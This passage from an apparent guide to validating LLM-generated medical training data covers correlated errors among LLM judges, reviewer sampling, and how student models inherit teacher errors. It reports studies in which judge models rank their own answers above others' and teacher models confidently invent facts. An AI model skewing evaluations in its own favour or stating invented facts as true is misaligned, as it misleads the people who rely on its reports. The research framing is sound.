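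More recent evidence also suggests that a panel of judges can outvote the only member that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

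Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that some wrong options attract many models, so two models can agree on one without being especially alike. Judges may also share fewer of a teacher's exact mistakes than these percentages suggest, because a teacher writing freely can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question allows. But a judge will probably miss a false belief that most models share, whatever the reason they share it.

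This is also a problem for methods that look for disagreement between models. Alongside its database check, CHECK has a statistical detector that relies on true answers staying stable across models and rewordings while invented ones vary. On the clinical trial answers, the detector had an AUC of 0.95, which means it would rank a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random fact 95% of the time. But a misconception shared by several models is also stable. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that errors learned from bad training data closely resemble facts, and they leave those errors to the database or an expert.

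### Is a judge from another family better?

Lu and colleagues had 37 models solve problems from nine datasets and check both their own and one another's solutions. Accuracy improved most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own work. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work but tended to gain less from checking their own.

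The gains were smaller for factual questions than for maths and logic. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but a judge working from memory can confirm that metformin may cause lactic acidosis only if it already knows this. Most added claims in dialogues are factual claims like this one. For claims that come from the record, the developer can make checking easier by showing the judge the record, so that it compares two texts instead of recalling a fact.

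Judges also tend to prefer their own writing. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that US doctors had asked in practice. Each model ranked all eight answers to every question, with their sources hidden. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared each model's rank for its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

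Simple remedies did little to reduce the bias. Without the scoring criteria, it was 1.26 places on a smaller set of questions. Revealing the names of the models reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, which are closer to training dialogues, the average bias was smaller but still between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The study shows that the judges disagree in favor of themselves, but it cannot yet show which of them are closest to medical opinion because doctors have not finished reviewing the answers.

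It also matters whether the judge ranks answers or scores them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, perhaps because it scores strictly in general. Terra's own dialogues will therefore have an advantage if a developer asks it to pick the best of several teachers' dialogues, but if the developer sets a pass mark instead, Terra may reject more of them than another judge would.

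Doubling an answer's length was also associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking, even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote it. Longer answers may have been more complete, but a filter that keeps the highest-ranked dialogues could select for padding, which is where teacher models add unsupported claims.

The evidence that judges favour other models from their own family is less consistent. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, but that figure includes answers they had written themselves. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while the Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on smaller Qwen models. A judge from another company may still be biased, since *Who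 Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved like them. It makes sense to start with a judge from another family, but the developer should choose between candidates by how many known errors each one catches.

### When the record is wrong

A dialogue can be faithful to its source record and still be false, and no check against that record will reveal the error. For example, CMeKG's metformin entry wrongly lists rifampicin as an ingredient. If a dialogue repeated this, a query for the ingredients would return rifampicin, and an entailment model would classify the claim as supported by the record.

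Mistakes in source data can be very common. Before building KGQAGen, Zhang and colleagues audited 16 public sets of questions based on knowledge graphs. They randomly sampled 300 questions from CWQ, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from most of the others, more than 1,000 in total. Two people familiar with such datasets reviewed each item independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the recorded answer was correct, whether the question was clear and whether the query, if there was one, was faithful.

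On average, only 57% of the items were correct. Scores ranged from 20% for MetaQA, a set of film questions, to 99% for FreeBaseQA, a set of trivia questions. WebQSP scored 52% and CWQ 49%, yet about 30 papers between 2023 and 2025 had used one or both to test their systems. For a score near 50%, a sample of 60 has a margin of error of around 13 points either way. WebQSP and CWQ had larger samples, which narrow the margin to about 10 points and 6 points respectively. Both scores would be poor even at the top of those ranges.

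These figures aren't error rates for the knowledge graphs themselves, because the people and programs that made the questions also introduced errors. For example, the recorded answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". Comparing the question and answer with a good record could catch that. Other answers were once correct but are now out of date, such as one that gives the president of Peru as Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Many of the sets rely on Freebase, a knowledge graph that closed that same year, so checking such an answer against Freebase would confirm the outdated answer.

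Rerunning the queries on a newer copy of the database, as Cattaneo and colleagues did, can catch facts that have changed, but not facts that were always wrong and that nobody has corrected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for KGQAGen, which inherits any errors in Wikidata.

Finding those errors requires a source outside the record. The best option is another reliable reference, such as the drug label for metformin. An LLM judge can also help if its prompt doesn't tell it to treat the record as correct. The developer could ask one judge whether the dialogue agrees with the record, then ask a second judge, which isn't shown the record, whether the dialogue is true. If a claim about rifampicin passes the first test but fails the second, someone should check the record.

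The judge may also mark a correct record as wrong. For instance, much of its training text could predate the 2016 change to metformin's kidney limits, so it might reject an up-to-date record. CHECK sends such conflicts to an expert whenever its database and its statistical detector disagree. The expert then has far fewer claims to read, but this method won't flag an error that both the record and the judge contain.

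## What can human reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

When automatic checks disagree, a person has to read the dialogue. Reviewers can also find errors that the checks missed, but their time is expensive and they make mistakes too. A developer can have them edit every dialogue, audit a sample, or review the prompts before the teacher writes anything.

### Editing every item

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA*, a test for medical models, mostly from difficult US exam questions. Because models might have seen the originals in training, the researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 4,683 questions, with instructions to preserve all the original information, and write new wrong options for the text-only ones. Licensed physicians then reviewed every question, corrected most of the faulty ones and deleted 223.

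| Fault the physicians found | Text questions (2,578) | Questions with images (2,105) |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent information | 73 | 217 |
| Inconsistent narrative | 5 | 70 |
| Badly formatted question | 15 | 100 |
| Source of the question still in the text | – | 53 |
| Options that did not apply | 399 | – |
| Unreasonable options | 15 | – |
| Badly formatted options | 21 | – |

The "inconsistent information" row is the closest match to a changed fact in a dialogue. It covers 290 questions, about 6% of the total. The paper doesn't define the category, but the reviewers were looking for missing information, factual errors and extra content. The most common fault was an option that the models invented and that didn't apply. About 15% of the text questions had this fault, five times the share of them with inconsistent information.

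These counts cover only the faults that the physicians noticed. A large drop in the number of faults found from earlier to later rounds of review would suggest that few were left, but the published counts combine all the rounds.

Reading 50,000 dialogues this carefully would take years. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the model answers to 801 questions into 4,467 single facts for *KnowMT-Bench*, a test of long answers about medicine, finance and law. Reviewers first looked for missing information, unsupported content and facts that combined separate claims, which took 10 to 20 minutes per item, or about 200 hours in total. They then checked one another's work and settled disagreements, which took another 100 hours.

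Reviewing 50,000 dialogues at 10 to 20 minutes each would take 8,300 to 16,700 hours, or roughly five to nine years of full-time work for one person. A second round at the same pace would add more than three years. Comparing a short answer with a single triple would be quicker. However, the reviewers of KnowMT-Bench had backgrounds in finance or computer science, and doctors' time would cost more than theirs.

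### Four physicians and three pairs

Reviewing prompts takes much less work than reviewing individual dialogues, because correcting one template improves every dialogue the teacher writes from it. For the Fully Open Meditron data, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues asked four physicians to review the templates before the main run. The panel had worked in emergency medicine, primary care, paediatrics, surgery, infectious disease and humanitarian work, across Europe, the United States and several African settings. For each template, the physicians independently reviewed three sample question-answer pairs and then discussed their disagreements.

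Their review led to four changes:

1. *Rules on outdated and controversial content.* The physicians refined these rules to protect treatments that are still standard where resources are scarce. A teacher told to avoid anything outdated might otherwise reject the best treatment that a rural clinic can offer.
2. *Time and place.* The templates now require a clear course of illness and a location, including where the patient has travelled. A fever means something different a week after a trip to a malaria region, so a case without these details can be unrealistic or impossible to diagnose.
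3. *Separate rules for questions and answers.* Questions may contain realistic but misleading details, while answers must keep strictly to the evidence. The same distinction would help with the metformin dialogue, where the woman may believe that half a dose is safe but the assistant may not.
4. *Sources and phrasing.* The physicians excluded weak sources, such as the medical wiki WikiDoc, and phrasing that was too specific to the United States.

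These changes fix problems in the instructions, not factual errors. A doctor with the right experience might notice such problems after reading only a few outputs, but a panel that had worked only in American hospitals could easily have missed the first and last.

Three pairs reliably reveal only very common faults. If a fault appears in half of a template's outputs, three random pairs have an 88% chance of including it. The chance falls to 27% for a fault in one output in ten, and to 3% for a fault in one in a hundred. Even if all three pairs are flawless, a fault could be in up to 63% of the outputs, at the 95% confidence level.

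The published prompts cover three kinds of data, one with two variants, so the panel probably read between 9 and 12 pairs. The teacher then wrote 384,800 examples. Gold-label resampling covered some of these, but it checks only the final answer. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues call the dataset "clinician-audited", which is generous, though they acknowledge that the review bounds "systematic but not item-level errors". Even that is too optimistic, because a systematic error can be rare. If a template went wrong only when a patient had kidney disease, all three of its samples might well be about patients with healthy kidneys. The paper also doesn't mention a second review of the revised templates.

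### How much a random sample can reveal

If a share *p* of the dialogues is faulty and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of meeting at least one faulty dialogue is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a bad template has put false advice about missed doses into 50 of 50,000 dialogues (0.1%). A reviewer who reads a random sample of 200 has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing at least one of them. The other 82% of the time, the reviewer never sees the false advice, and the developer may train on all 50 dialogues.

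A clean sample does put a limit on the error rate. According to the *rule of three*, if *n* random items contain no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. (The approximation is poor for very small samples, so the 63% above comes from the exact formula.)

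| Dialogues read, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Faulty dialogues this allows in 50,000 | Reading time at 10–20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 750 | 33–67 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 167–333 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 500–1,000 hours |

Reviewing two hundred dialogues takes about two weeks at most, so an audit of that size is well worth doing. But even if reviewers find no errors, the audit shows only that probably fewer than 1.5% of dialogues contain one, which may not be good enough for advice about medicines.

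Samples are much better at measuring common errors. Zuo and colleagues had GPT-4o label each exam question by whether it tested complex reasoning. People then checked 890 of the labels and found 39 wrong. The error rate was therefore 4.4%, plus or minus about 1.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether to keep the labels.

### Choosing what to read

A *stratified* sample takes a set number of dialogues from each group, such as each template. This can make a rare fault much easier to find. Suppose the data comes from 40 templates, and the only faulty dialogues are the 50 produced by one small template. A reviewer who reads five dialogues from each template reads only 200 in total, but is certain to see five faulty ones.

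Stratifying by template doesn't help with every fault. If each of the 40 templates produced 1,250 dialogues and 4% of the dialogues from one template were faulty, there would again be 50 faulty dialogues. A sample of five dialogues from that template would have about an 18% chance of including a faulty one, the same as the random sample. Stratifying helps most when a template produces few dialogues and a large share of them are faulty.

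A developer can also stratify the sample by risk, so that reviewers read more of the dialogues about doses, pregnancy, children or drug interactions, many of which a program can find by keyword search. This directs reviewers to the errors most likely to hurt someone, but it distorts the overall error rate unless the developer weights each group by its share of the data. Suppose high-risk dialogues are 5% of the data, and a reviewer finds 10 errors in 100 of them and 2 errors in 100 of the others. The sample has an error rate of 6%, but the best estimate for the whole dataset is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.4%. The simplest approach is to estimate the error rate from a random sample and look for dangerous errors in a separate high-risk sample.

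### What experts miss

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error they read. If they catch only half, the chance of finding the bad advice in a random sample of 200 falls from 18% to about 10%, and the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample rises from 1.5% to 3%.

Experts can find a wrong answer convincing even when they know it is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Roy, Khatua and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 5,072 questions from the US medical licensing exam and explain its choices. It got 919 wrong. The researchers recruited 44 people with degrees in medicine or related fields, three quarters of whom had clinical experience. Three of them reviewed each of 300 wrong answers and were shown the correct one. They could mark one or more of seven types of error, or call the response reasonable, meaning the explanation contained no incorrect facts or flawed reasoning.

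At least two reviewers agreed on a label for 191 of the 300 answers. They labelled 28.78% of answers as reasonable. Models newer than GPT-4 write at least as fluently, so their mistakes may be just as convincing.

The figure is only a rough miss rate. The reviewers already knew that GPT-4 had chosen the wrong option, so a reviewer without the answer key might have missed more. But exam questions often ask for the best of several defensible options, and two reviewers questioned the answer key. When Roy and colleagues asked GPT-4 the questions again five months later, it corrected 47 of the answers with agreed labels, including 27 that reviewers had called reasonable, so many were probably close calls.

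The reviewers also had only about five minutes per answer, and three of them complained that the work was very time-consuming. Even at that pace, reading 50,000 dialogues once would take about 4,200 hours.

Reviewers can disagree about much simpler errors too. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025) used two models to search 55,339 real chest X-ray reports for errors such as "left" in place of "right" or a missing "no". The models agreed on an error in 606 reports, and two radiologists checked 200 of these. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 reports, and neither did in 37. They disagreed about the other 64, nearly a third of the reports they checked. A developer with a single reviewer would never see this disagreement. The study can't measure how many errors the models missed, because the radiologists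 read only flagged reports.

Reviewers can still disagree when they have the source text in front of them. For KnowMT-Bench, three people judged whether a text supported, contradicted or did not settle each of 1,687 statements. Cohen's kappa for each pair of reviewers was between 0.60 and 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues settled the differences by majority vote, which requires paying three people for every judgement.

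A developer can find out how much reviewers miss by planting known errors among the dialogues and counting how many they catch. The planted errors need checking first, because a careful reviewer will appear to have missed any error that isn't there. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 to insert labelled errors into made-up radiology reports, and two experts checked 198 of them. The error matched its label in 95% of the left/right cases, but in only 63% of the cases where GPT-4 was supposed to add or remove a negation.

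### Seeing the model's answer first

An editor who corrects the teacher's dialogues sees the teacher's answer before forming an opinion. This can cause *anchoring*, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with a model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster, and their labels moved closer to the model's. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key, the models' scores rose sharply. A developer who measures a teacher model's accuracy by how many of its dialogues people approve could overestimate it in the same way.

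Those tasks had no single right answer, so some of the influence may have been harmless. Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts on questions that do have a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

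| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after a bad suggestion. The experiment used staged suggestions with an unusually high error rate, so its figures can't be used to predict how often dialogue reviewers will make mistakes. But reviewers come to trust a good teacher model in much the same way, and a pharmacist who has read a hundred correct dialogues may well read the next one less carefully.

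Medical experiments with AI advice have produced similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the benefit. Developers who hire junior reviewers to save money are therefore probably choosing the people most easily swayed by the teacher model.

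Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch errors. The medical education review notes that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. Much of a training dialogue is explanation, and the claims it adds to the source knowledge are often the hardest part to check.

One remedy is to hide the model's answer until reviewers have made their own judgements. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project on what comments reveal about their writers, did this with its annotators. Their judgements stayed independent, and they could still use the model's labels to find things they had missed. For example, the model gave the label "vegetarian", which people had overlooked, to an Italian comment complaining that something didn't look vegetarian.

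A pharmacist could review dialogues in the same way. She would first read only the patient's question and the source record, and write down what a safe answer must include. Then she would compare the teacher's answer with her notes. If she had written "no metformin at any dose", she would be less likely to accept a gently worded suggestion to start with half a tablet. This takes longer than reading the dialogue straight through, so it makes most sense for the high-risk sample.

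### Matching the review to the fault

Reviewers need different materials to find different faults:

| What the reviewer has open | Faults they can find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue alone | Contradictions, garbled text, replies that don't answer the question | An assistant rules out metformin, then explains how to take it |
| The source record | Changed numbers, dropped conditions, changes in certainty | The record has "below 30" and the dialogue has "below 15" |
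| An outside source, such as the drug label | Errors in the record, false added claims | Rifampicin as an ingredient of metformin tablets |
| Many dialogues together | Repeated wording, gaps in coverage, lopsided patterns | The correct option is nearly always B |

Some contradictions are obvious without medical training. Roy and colleagues print GPT-4's answer to a multiple-choice question about Friedreich's ataxia, a genetic disease. The correct option says the faulty gene is on chromosome 9. GPT-4 rejects it because the gene is at a specific place on chromosome 9, "not just chromosome 9", even though that would make the option true.

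A wrong number is much harder to notice. "Below 15" reads as smoothly as "below 30", so a reviewer without the record has to know the limit already to catch the error. An expert may know it, but is less likely to know every drug limit in a large knowledge base. Putting the record next to the dialogue takes little effort and makes these errors easier to catch, though claims that aren't in the record still need to be checked against an outside source.

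Patterns across the whole dataset are nearly impossible to see by reading one dialogue at a time. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a program to monitor whether the correct answers to their exam-style questions appeared too often in some positions, and had a model label the questions by topic and type of patient. Cardiology's share rose from 3.7% in the source questions to 32.7% in the new exam-style ones, and the share about adults rose from 35.8% to 84.6%. A reviewer could approve a thousand of these questions about adults with heart disease without noticing anything wrong, because each could be accurate.

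Programs can count how often a pattern occurs, but a person has to decide whether it is a fault. Meditron's emergency cases rose from 15.0% to 38.7% in another part of the data, as the researchers intended. The shift towards adults is harder to defend, since they had also set out to address the shortage of children and older people. Some of that shift may not be real if the original questions often left out the patient's age. Both readers and programs may miss other problems, because a student can pick up traits from its teacher that are not visible in any single dialogue.

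## Does the student copy the teacher's mistakes?

Some errors will get past every filter and reviewer into the training text. The student is likely to learn them, because the SFT loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, including the frequencies of the errors.

Suppose the training data has 100 dialogues about metformin's kidney limit. Eighty give the correct eGFR of 30, and 20 give 15. If the student assigns "30" a probability of *p* and "15" the rest, its average loss on that number is

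$$L(p) = -0.8 \log p - 0.2 \log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.8, where it is 0.50. A student that was 99% sure of the right answer would have a loss of 0.93, so training would push it back towards the wrong answer, "15".

Whether a user sees the error depends on how the finished product picks its words. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it gives the limit as 15 in a fifth of its answers. If it uses *greedy decoding*, which always takes the likeliest token, it never does. In between, it matters a great deal whether the 20 wrong dialogues agree with one another. This table shows how often a student that had matched the data perfectly would give a wrong limit (a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results):

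| Wrong dialogues out of 100 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, all giving 15 | 20% | 5.9% | 0% |
| 20, all giving different limits | 20% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 60, all giving 15 | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 60, all giving different limits | 60% | 3.6% | 0% |

With greedy decoding, the student gives the answer that is most common in the teacher's dialogues. If the teacher's errors differ each time, the student can answer correctly even when most of the dialogues are wrong, because the right answer can still be more common than any single wrong one. But an error that the teacher repeats in the same form, a *systematic error*, can become more common than the right answer, and the student then copies it.

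A rare fact may appear in only one dialogue. If the teacher gets an obscure drug interaction wrong in that dialogue, fine-tuning pushes the student only towards the error, because no other dialogue gives the correct answer. The student may still retain the right answer from its earlier training, or one example may be too little to teach it anything.

The student can also learn different answers for different kinds of question. If all 20 wrong dialogues came from one template in which a nurse asks the question, the student could learn to tell patients 30 and nurses 15. It would then give the wrong answer every time a nurse asked, even though only a fifth of the dialogues are wrong.

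### Random errors and false rules

The arithmetic assumes that a student favours true answers only to the extent that they are more frequent in its training data. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in some datasets and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in others.

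Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave the correct solution with the total probability it gave all the wrong solutions the error-making program could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability. The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed the false rule (49.3% when the solutions were equally long). So the model modestly favored the correct solution over random errors, but not over errors that followed a coherent false rule.

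Greedy decoding widened the gap. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule instead of half, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. This rose to 90% of comparisons when 80% of the solutions followed the false rule.

The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem. It lost to the correct answer, which got 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no full explanation for this.

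An earlier version of the paper reported a much stronger preference for the truth, with the 86-million-parameter models scoring 87.4%. It had compared each correct solution with a single wrong one, and the correct solution easily beats any one wrong solution when the errors are spread across many. Krestnikov withdrew three claims after making the fairer comparison. Other findings that models "prefer" true statements could have the same flaw.

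The test most like a faulty knowledge base used Wikipedia paragraphs. In half of the text, a program replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models ranked the true paragraph higher in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. But these models had no prior training. A student already trained on many texts about France should be less likely to pick up such errors, at least about common facts.

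### An error planted in the teacher

*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students copy a teacher's mistakes by planting an error in the teacher, using pretrained models. The task was to score eight items, such as shopping results, and return the scores as a JSON list. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on lists that had a 20% chance of stopping after the seventh item. The teachers then closed the list early in 19% to 22% of their answers, while students trained on correct lists did so in at most one answer out of 808. In a second version, the teachers repeated an item's ID.

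The researchers then trained students in three ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, which is also how training dialogues are used. The other two were forms of *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher gives feedback on every token. One used forward KL as its objective and the other used reverse KL. Both are versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

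| Student and planted error | Teacher's error rate | Fine-tuned on teacher's text | Own answers, forward KL | Own answers, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, list cut short | 19.4% | +19.8 | +13.4 | under +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, list cut short | 21.8% | +19.2 | +19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, list cut short | 22.0% | +20.5 | +19.7 | under +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, list cut short | 22.0% | +23.2 | +16.4 | 0 |
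| Qwen3.5 4B, list cut short | 22.0% | +22.6 | +14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, list cut short | 20.8% | +20.0 | +23.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, repeated ID | 20.1% | +18.5 | +19.9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, repeated ID | 18.8% | +21.3 | +14.3 | 0 |

The last three columns show how many percentage points the student's error rate rose from a starting rate of almost zero. As expected from the loss, ordinary fine-tuning brought every student to within three points of its teacher's error rate.

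The two on-policy objectives differ in whose choices they train on. Under forward KL, the student learns to predict what the teacher would write next at each point in the student's answer. Under reverse KL, the student samples a token, then makes it more or less likely depending on whether the teacher assigns it a higher or lower probability than the student does, so a student that almost never closes the list early gets very little feedback on doing so.

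Li and colleagues put this in a formula. If the teacher makes the error with probability *q* and the student with probability *p*, the push towards the error is proportional to

$$\text{forward: } q - p \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

With *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.0007, the forward push is about 0.2 and the reverse push about 0.004, roughly 50 times weaker. To test the explanation, the researchers made the reverse push as strong as the forward one at the point where the list could end. With no other change, the students learned the error.

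Reverse KL delays errors like this but doesn't reliably prevent them. The results in the table come from 42 training steps, and after 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students were making the error about as often as the teacher. Students that already made the error in 0.1% to 0.3% of their answers learned it within 42 steps. The formula also predicted the speed of learning poorly, so a developer can't use it to calculate a safe amount of training. Both on-policy methods also need the teacher's token probabilities during training, which a stored file of dialogues does not contain.

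Testing with greedy decoding, a common method that always picks the most likely token, would have missed the error in the Qwen3 students. They completed the list about 80% of the time, so the most likely token was nearly always the right one. Their greedy answers stayed almost perfect, while their sampled answers failed at the teacher's rate. In Olmo 3 and Llama, greedy tests revealed some of the damage. A developer should therefore ask the same question many times, at the temperature the product will use.

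A cut-off list is very different from a false statement about a medicine. The study's closest equivalent to such a statement is a database-query task in which the teacher sometimes wrote "LIMIT 2" instead of "LIMIT 1", which leaves the query valid but changes its result. The teacher made this mistake in 12.9% of relevant answers. On training questions chosen to include this decision, forward KL brought the student's error rate to 13.5%, and reverse KL left it at zero.

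Longer errors may not transfer so exactly. When the teacher inserted a made-up ten-token ID in 18.5% of its answers, a student trained with forward KL invented IDs in 12.3% of its own, but never the teacher's ID. Li and colleagues don't report results for ordinary fine-tuning on either of these errors.

The planted errors were also very frequent. Fine-tuning used about 9,000 of the teacher's answers, so the Qwen3 student saw the list cut short roughly 1,700 times. A false claim about one drug might appear in only five dialogues out of 50,000, and these experiments can't show whether a student would learn the claim from so few examples.

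### The study-abroad advisor

The best-documented case with errors that nobody planted is a small model that advises people who want to study abroad. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) describes how Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 2,676 conversations between applicants and an advisor. A program filled question templates with random countries, degrees and sources of funding, and Gemini answered from memory rather than from source records.

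No step tested whether the advice in the data was true. The data passed every format check, with valid files, correctly alternating speakers, no empty fields and no duplicate conversations. A search for repeated replies found only four.

Hosen fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,274 of the conversations and compared it with the original Mistral on 50 questions from the remaining conversations. A Claude model scored the answers without being told which model had produced them.

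| Measure | Original Mistral | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Gemini's answers (BERTScore) | 0.098 | 0.161 |
| Accuracy, out of 3 | 2.14 | 1.74 |
| Helpfulness, out of 3 | 2.14 | 1.82 |
| Questions on which the judge preferred it (18 ties) | 23 | 9 |

Fine-tuning made the model write more like Gemini and give worse advice. Gemini had also written the reference answers, so a developer who measured only similarity to them would have considered the training a success.

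The judge gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 questions, and the original model scored higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of these against official sources and found four confident errors by the fine-tuned model on questions that the original had answered correctly. The original model had not done better by refusing to answer, as it held back on only two of the 50 questions and the fine-tuned one on one. Hosen then looked for similar errors in the training data:

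| Fine-tuned model's error | Related error in Gemini's text |
|---|---|
| International students in Australia can join Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months | They may be eligible after 12 months |
| Stanford has a "Bachelor of Medicine", with admission steps | Oxford has a "Bachelor of Medicine", with entry requirements |
| Named scholarships, apparently non-existent, for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Commonwealth Scholarships are open to Brazilians, though Brazil is not in the Commonwealth |
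| Harvard Medical School requires all applicants to take the GRE, a general graduate admissions test | Harvard Medical School has a master's in data science, with invented requirements |

The Medicare error is the most convincing match. International students generally can't join Medicare however long they stay, and must buy private health insurance to keep their visa. The student model changed the number of months but kept the false idea that time in the country earns eligibility. The Harvard match is weak, because a non-existent master's degree has little to do with the GRE. Hosen matched errors by type, and none of the four matches involves a copied sentence.

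To estimate how common errors were in the training data, Hosen took a random sample of 40 of Gemini's answers. Eleven (28%) contained a clearly false claim, and 16 (40%) did if less certain cases are included. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be from about 16% to 55%.

The case has other weaknesses. One LLM judge scored both the models' answers and the sample of training data, so its biases could affect both results. No person checked its verdicts on the sample. Hosen trained only one model. Gemini 1.0 Pro was a weak teacher even in 2024, and a current model would probably make far fewer errors, especially if it had records to work from.

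Hosen also did not compare the change in accuracy on questions whose related training answers were correct with the change on questions whose related answers were wrong. That comparison could settle the cause. If accuracy fell only in the second group, the errors in the data would be the cause. If it fell in both, fine-tuning itself was doing harm, perhaps because training on unfamiliar facts had made the model more likely to invent things. The four matches show that the data could have caused the student's errors, and the Medicare match makes this likely in that case.

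The advisor may also have learned Gemini's confidence. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly before learning from a teacher but got wrong afterwards. On factual questions, the students had often picked up the teacher's overconfidence and invented an answer when they should have been unsure. Letting them reason for longer doesn't fix this, because reasoning can't recover a fact the model never learned. *It's All Training* (2026) argues for preventing such errors by basing every fact in the training text on a real Wikipedia passage. Starting from a knowledge base serves the same purpose.

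### Style without facts

According to Hosen's summary, the influential 2023 paper *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) found that students trained to imitate a stronger model's answers reproduced its style but not its factual accuracy. The advisor fits that description fairly well.

The older finding that students learn mainly a teacher's style is out of date as a general rule. The small models that O'Neill and colleagues trained on varied examples of invented facts could often apply those facts to new questions, and the students in ErrOPD closely matched their teachers' error rates. These results show that fine-tuning can teach specific content, true or false, when the data repeats it often enough. The older finding may still hold for broad collections of a stronger model's answers, in which most facts appear once or not at all.

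### Why more data does not correct a biased teacher

Statistical theory divides a teacher's error into *bias*, which is the same every time, and *noise*, which varies. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, work this out for linear regression, where the student learns to predict a number. If the teacher answers each question *k* times and the student trains on the average, the student's expected squared error is, in simplified notation,

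$$E = b^2 + \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{k} + \sigma_0^2$$

Here *b*² is the error from the teacher's bias, σ² is the variance of its noise, *c* depends on the training questions, and σ₀² is randomness in the true answers that no model can predict. Averaging the teacher's answers reduces only the middle term. Suppose the right number is 30 and a teacher's answers centre on 35, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected squared error is 125 for a single answer, 50 for the average of four and 26 for the average of a hundred. It can't fall below 25, which is *b*².

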